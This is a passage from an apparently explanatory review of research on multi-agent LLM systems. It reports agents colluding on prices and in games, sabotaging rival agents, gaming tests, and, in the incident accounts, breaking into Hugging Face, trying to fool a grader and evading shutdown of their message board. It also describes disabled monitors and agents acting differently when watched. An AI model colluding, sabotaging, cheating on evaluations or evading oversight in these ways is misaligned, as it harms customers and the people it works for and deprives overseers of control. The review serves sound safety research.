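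An explicit ethical warning reduced acceptance most. With one, the larger models in the main test accepted at most 16% of offers, though three of the four small models still accepted more than half. The newer models also accepted fewer offers in many cases when told that an evaluator could inspect their decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every offer that mentioned an evaluator, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see the decision.

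The choice of partner also prevented alliances. GPT-4.1 usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the hints, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. One agent that refuses can protect a mixed group, at least if the others keep choosing it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused fair tools that were open to everyone, so its refusals don't prove that it recognised the unfairness.

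To see what happened after acceptance, Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score per game roughly tripled. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the outsiders' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 once the channel opened, while the allies' own score didn't clearly change, which looks more like sabotage than profitable collusion. Because the hints in Liar's Bar included an explicit instruction that partners not challenge each other, the results with hints are weaker evidence of what agents devise for themselves.

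### Agents given only a goal

A team led from the University of Notre Dame looked for group problems that agents cause without being told to. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that competing sellers drifted towards high prices, and that pairs of agents competing for cheap computing time helped each other to the front of the queue. Such coalitions formed in four of six trials, according to the project page, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025). The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

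Six trials show that sellers can collude, but not how often they do. The sellers may also have been able to signal to each other. In the project page's example, three sellers settle on the same high price, helped by remarks such as "I intend to hold my price to reflect quality," which a rival could read as an invitation to do the same.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each agent saw the prices from earlier rounds and the demand for its own product, but could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-term profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was also a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result for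 GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and for pairs that use different kinds of pricing agent.

An invented example shows why an agent might do this without any agreement. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week while both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts the other earns 18 for one week, after which the rival cuts its price too and both earn 4 a week. Over ten weeks, undercutting earns $18 + 9 \times 4 = 54$, while keeping the price high earns 100. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has good reason to keep its price high.

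Fish and colleagues found evidence that concern about price wars led the agents to set higher prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several rounds, the kind of punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

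Prices and profits were higher when the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. With the first wording, the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would. Neither wording suggests collusion, so a regulator who read the prompts would have little reason to suspect either firm.

Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad one, which covers algorithms that produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same definition. The narrower definition used here also requires coordination, and the agents' fear of retaliation is good evidence of that. Customers pay more under either definition. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a similar effect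 beyond pricing, in which agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

### Are the agents only playing a part?

A model told to play a conspirator may only be following its role, and this objection applies fully to the OASIS studies. The prompts in the fraud study told the agents to deceive as many users as possible, and almost none of the models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time, and only Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing. The experiments therefore measure obedience and skill, and can't establish that agents would collude without being told to. They are still relevant to misuse, because a criminal can write the same prompt.

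The objection is weaker for the secret tools, since nobody told the agents to accept them. But Liar's Bar is a game about lying, and its standard prompt included an instruction to maximise points and survival. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the eight open models in the comparison changed little. Some models were evidently responding to the goal of the game, but that can't explain the acceptances that remained.

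An agent might also assume that a tool offered by the game's designer is within the rules. The researchers tested this by removing the designer from the description, and most models still accepted the tool. Players in a bluffing game might still see a secret alliance as part of the game, and a model could be much more careful with a company's money. The results are therefore better evidence that models are willing to collude in competitive games than that they would do so in office work.

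The evidence for collusion is weaker in cooperative teams, where nobody has asked the agents to compete. In Colosseum, agents without a collusive prompt talked differently in private but did not reliably act differently. Real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, may be more informative than another office simulation.

The pricing study gives the best reply to the objection, because its agents were not assigned the role of conspirators and their instruction was one that any business might write. The models may have reproduced the standard answer to a textbook problem about two competing firms. But a firm that used the same model to set real prices could get that answer too, without asking for it.

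Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried telling agents to behave fairly or not to collude. The agents often kept colluding when it was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. Obedience can't easily explain this, since colluding went against their instructions. The researchers recommend enforcing the rules through audits and incentives that make collusion unprofitable, rather than relying on prompt instructions.

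## Whether the findings hold outside the libraries

A result from a library experiment won't hold in another system if it depends on something that system lacks. Most of the experiments described so far share some or all of six conditions, which researchers adopted for convenience or because they were the libraries' defaults.

| Condition | In a typical library experiment | Finding that might change without it |
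|---|---|---|
| Roles come from prompts | A few sentences make one agent a programmer and another a reviewer | ChatDev's programs run far less often when its roles are deleted |
| Agents take turns writing text | One agent writes while the others wait | Agents repeat steps, miss the end of a task or exchange endless goodbyes |
| Agents trust each other's messages | Nothing in the prompts suggests that a teammate might be wrong or lying | Planted errors and hostile instructions reach the whole team |
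| All agents run on one base model | The same model plays programmer and reviewer | A reviewer shares the programmer's blind spots, and one attack works on everyone |
| Tasks are short | A run takes minutes | Agents rarely repair each other's errors |
| Researchers write in the misbehaviour | A prompt tells an agent to deceive, or a researcher corrupts a message | Fraud succeeds at a certain rate, and a faulty agent does a certain amount of damage |

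Researchers have relaxed each of these conditions, but rarely one at a time, so it is often hard to tell which change affected the results.

### Failures that come from the set-up

Some measured failures have almost nothing to do with cooperation. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt more than 20 methods, including AutoGen and CAMEL, in one code base to compare them on equal terms. One of them, AgentVerse, starts by having a model recruit a team by listing a set number of experts in a fixed format. If the model gets the format wrong, the program can't read the list, and the run ends without an answer.

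With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 22% of AgentVerse's failures on graduate-level science questions, 53% on a general knowledge test and 57% on competition mathematics. The shares for the science questions add up to 102%, so one of them is probably a misprint. Someone using MAST might label these runs premature terminations, though no agent had misunderstood another. A program that tolerated looser formatting, or a better model, would remove many of these errors. On the knowledge test, AgentVerse fell far behind the other methods only with the two smallest of four Qwen models.

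Grading can also count correct answers as failures. On the mathematics problems, AgentVerse running on Llama-3.3-70B scored 79.0% when a language model graded the answers and 25.6% when a rule compared their text. The two model-based graders agreed with human graders more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best rule-based grader, so most of the drop came from grading errors.

Changing the base model can reverse a comparison even when the models are large. Averaged over ten benchmarks, AgentVerse beat a single call to Llama-3.3-70B by 2.3 percentage points but lost to a single call to Qwen-2.5-72B by 0.9. Of two methods for writing code, EvoMAC did best on GPT-4o-mini and MapCoder did best on Llama. Huang, Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because EvoMAC's developers tuned its prompts on GPT-4o-mini. If they are right, researchers who test on only one model can mistake a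 poor match between prompts and model for a weakness in how the agents are organised.

Tools change the mix of failures too. Early CAMEL had no tools, so it couldn't make errors in using them. OWL, a newer system whose authors include CAMEL's lead author, failed 66% of a set of assistant tasks that required searching the web and reading files. Errors in using tools caused 45% of those failures, and wrong final answers caused 37%.

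### Agents with their own computers

Current systems relax several of the six conditions at once. The models of 2023 needed elaborate role prompts partly because nobody had trained them to work together. OpenAI now trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool, which lets a model decide during a task to launch a few subagents, give them parts of the work and exchange information with them. The model chooses how to divide the work as the task proceeds, whereas ChatDev's developers fixed the division in advance.

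Agents may also work in parallel for long periods, each on its own computer. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes the AI Village, where agents share a goal, keep memory files and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Agents that work at the same time don't need a rule for who speaks next, but they can overwrite each other's files, which strict turn-taking prevents. AutoGen was built around conversation, so results from it may miss this kind of failure.

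Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments on agents of this newer kind, all running on Claude models. In the first, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could search wherever they liked. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the same code.

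Using the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of its finds were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Without those, the group would have found about 32, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost.

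Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the methods complemented each other. The experiment can't show how much the forum helped, because the coordinated agents could also choose where to look. A third group that could choose where to look but not communicate would have separated the two effects.

#### Roles and shared work

In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified what kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, which suggests that role prompts affect the models of 2026 less than they affected ChatDev's agents. But the evidence is weak because all the games were bad, and the benefit of a better prompt may not be visible when every group fails.

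The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 group had a high acceptance rate and also did much shared work. Anyone who had tested only Opus 4.6 might have concluded that large groups of agents can't share code.

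Agents running on the same model also tended to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents that had to share a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. MAST has no label for this, since no single agent did anything very strange and no message went wrong. Anthropic expects more variety among real agents, which will have different histories and often different models.

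#### Whom to believe

The library experiments seldom gave agents a reason to doubt a teammate. Anthropic tested whether agents would notice on their own that a teammate was unreliable. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 0.62 for agents running on Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5. Experiments with older models may therefore overstate how easily a false report misleads the newest ones. However, the test involved false facts, and an agent that notices contradictions could still obey a hostile instruction.

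Another test required agents to believe a teammate who disagreed with everyone else. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts shared by all four favored the wrong choice, and the facts held by only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of four running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

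This is the same weakness that made a solver in an earlier mathematics run give up the correct answer, so it is good evidence that the problem wasn't limited to that system. A prompt telling agents to be more sceptical might help them resist the lying scout but make them less likely to believe a lone colleague with a decisive fact.

#### Agents with conflicting goals

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same model had to translate the same program on a shared machine, each into a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. The researchers set up the conflict based on something they had seen in real use, but they didn't tell the agents to fight.

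Every model tested began to sabotage the other agents. Agents locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. They tended to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its user's instructions.

Outcomes differed greatly between models, each of which was run 120 times. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though in some it first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mythos Preview is also very capable but often used force before it made peace.

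A truce wasn't always what the users wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their assignments. This was peaceful, but no user had agreed to it. Unlike the teams in Colosseum, these agents had no joint score for judging which outcome was best.

### Price fixing without an instruction to collude

In a separate Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't say how far the prices were above cost, so the matching could have been ordinary competition.

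Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, relaxes more conditions. Models from different developers run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They can email each other, and their score is the money they have at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge three dollars for bottled water.

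Later models varied in how readily they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. A month later, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

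The cartels didn't always last. In a July round between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) recounts. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. An agreement that members quickly break may cost customers little, so counting agreements could overstate the harm.

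Both articles also report that Opus 5 finished first with about $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a business alone. In the competition, Opus 5 broke the most agreements but came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

Part of this behaviour comes from training. Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the lies, threats and cartels to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that it left this training out for Opus 4.8. The change seems to have helped, though Anderson's statement that the behaviours disappeared is too strong, since Andon Labs still saw some cartels. Some agents may also have treated the simulation as a game, since Opus 4.6 indicated that it knew it was in one.

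### Coordination that nobody arranged

In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task of exploiting a particular software flaw. Some agents discovered they could leave each other notes in an internal store of software packages.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and the agents' reasoning. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and took no payment from OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

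The first message asked for help with an impossible task. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a way to cheat and aimed to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored.

No prompt gave any agent a role in a group, but the agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others specialised, set up mailboxes and agreed on signals to pause or veto an action. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents in the libraries rarely organise themselves this way, perhaps because the developer assigns their roles in advance and the run ends within minutes.

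The group also made mistakes much like those in the library experiments. Agents duplicated work and ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The most wasteful mistake was a shared false belief. The agents concluded from a published paper about the test that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this grader, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Within hours of the first message, they had a way to calculate answers that would have earned full marks.

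#### How much the agents influenced each other

Some agents cited other agents' behaviour as a reason to join the attack. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

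These figures don't show that the group corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. There was also no comparison group of similar agents without a board. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in how the test was scored, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping others. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely.

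Training had probably encouraged the agents to coordinate, though nobody had assigned them to do so. OpenAI believes its models applied what they had learned from practising with the official collaboration tool to situations where the tool was missing. Agents had been leaving notes in the package store during training since May, and the research model trained during this period. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents found a way to restore the board after engineers shut it down. The independent investigation gives a less deliberate account, in which an agent testing the limits of the package store realised it could use directory names to ask for help.

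#### The conditions of the test

OpenAI was trying to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Anderson adds that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring. General security tools did raise alerts, including one on 27 June, before the attack. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had mostly covered other kinds of work.

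In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents would do this. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and the independent investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found errors in those agents' work and couldn't rule out deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account. The main events are well supported because OpenAI's report describes them too, but the detailed counts of motives and message types are less certain.

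#### The British tests

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case. In late July AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from a single agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. A human reviewer rejected the code.

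One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had created. It deliberately published its login details so that others could use the accounts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

AISI had switched off the developers' security filters and deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents didn't escape from their test environment. It hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the agent believe there was no legitimate solution. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the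 agents believed they were dealing with real people.

### What the incidents add to the library findings

Both incidents show agents coordinating without a role prompt, an assigned partner or a channel anyone had meant them to use. This partly answers the objection that colluding agents are only role-playing. These agents were pursuing the goal of their test, but nobody had told them to form a group. The incidents also show that a developer can't identify every route between agents from the conversation pattern alone. A package store or a public website can serve as a message board if several agents can write to it.

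These cases don't confirm the rates measured in the libraries. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 joined the board, but agents with impossible tasks and large budgets were much more likely to look for it, so the rate would have been different with easier tasks. The nine out of 43 runs with Mythos 5 aren't a general rate of misbehaviour either, because an agent that finds another's accounts and instructions isn't an independent case. In experiments that repeat a run many times, an early run may also influence later ones if the runs share any storage that agents can write to.

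The speed at which agents joined OpenAI's board also does not confirm the spread model, in which each carrier infects others through random meetings. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours only 76 had. Participation grew much further on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more agents. Agents found the board by exploring a shared store, so participation depended more on how many people or programs searched that store than on how often agents met.

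### Failures of groups or failures of particular systems

One view is that these failures recur in any group of agents, whatever library it uses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They list six kinds of failure to expect even when one organisation controls all the agents. Errors cascade, messages get lost or misread, and similar models fail together. Agents also conform to a mistaken majority, misjudge what other agents know or want, and pursue goals that make sense individually but harm the group.

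The list dates from July 2025, and later experiments produced good examples of most of its entries. The 18 identical branch names show how alike agents on one model can be, the hiring decisions show conformity, and the fight over the program shows agents misjudging each other's aims. These matches are less impressive because the list's six categories are so broad that almost any trouble between agents would fit one of them.

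The opposing position is that the findings are specific to the prompts, conversation patterns and models that researchers tested. AgentVerse's format errors are the clearest example. The failure lists that AdaMAST built for six domains had an average overlap of only 0.14, although differences in wording explain some of the low overlap. A different system prompt greatly reduced break-ins in OpenAI's tests, and a change in training made cartels rarer. With the same task and tools, the share of fights that ended in a truce ranged from a small minority to 98% across Claude models.

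The first position is mostly about which kinds of failure can happen and the second about how often they do, so the two conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about whether better models will eventually make the list of failures obsolete. Anthropic thinks good coordination doesn't follow naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. Its results on this are mixed. Newer models were better at spotting liars and merging code, but Mythos Preview often resorted to force.

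The test with divided facts could help to settle this. A single Mythos 5 agent with all the facts is right almost every time, while a group of four that has to pool them is right about 85% of the time. The model and the decision are the same in both cases, so the remaining gap comes from having to share the facts through conversation. If future models close that gap without special prompts, at least one weakness attributed to groups in general will turn out to have been a weakness of the models. If single agents keep improving at harder decisions and groups keep falling short of them, the organisational explanation will look much stronger.
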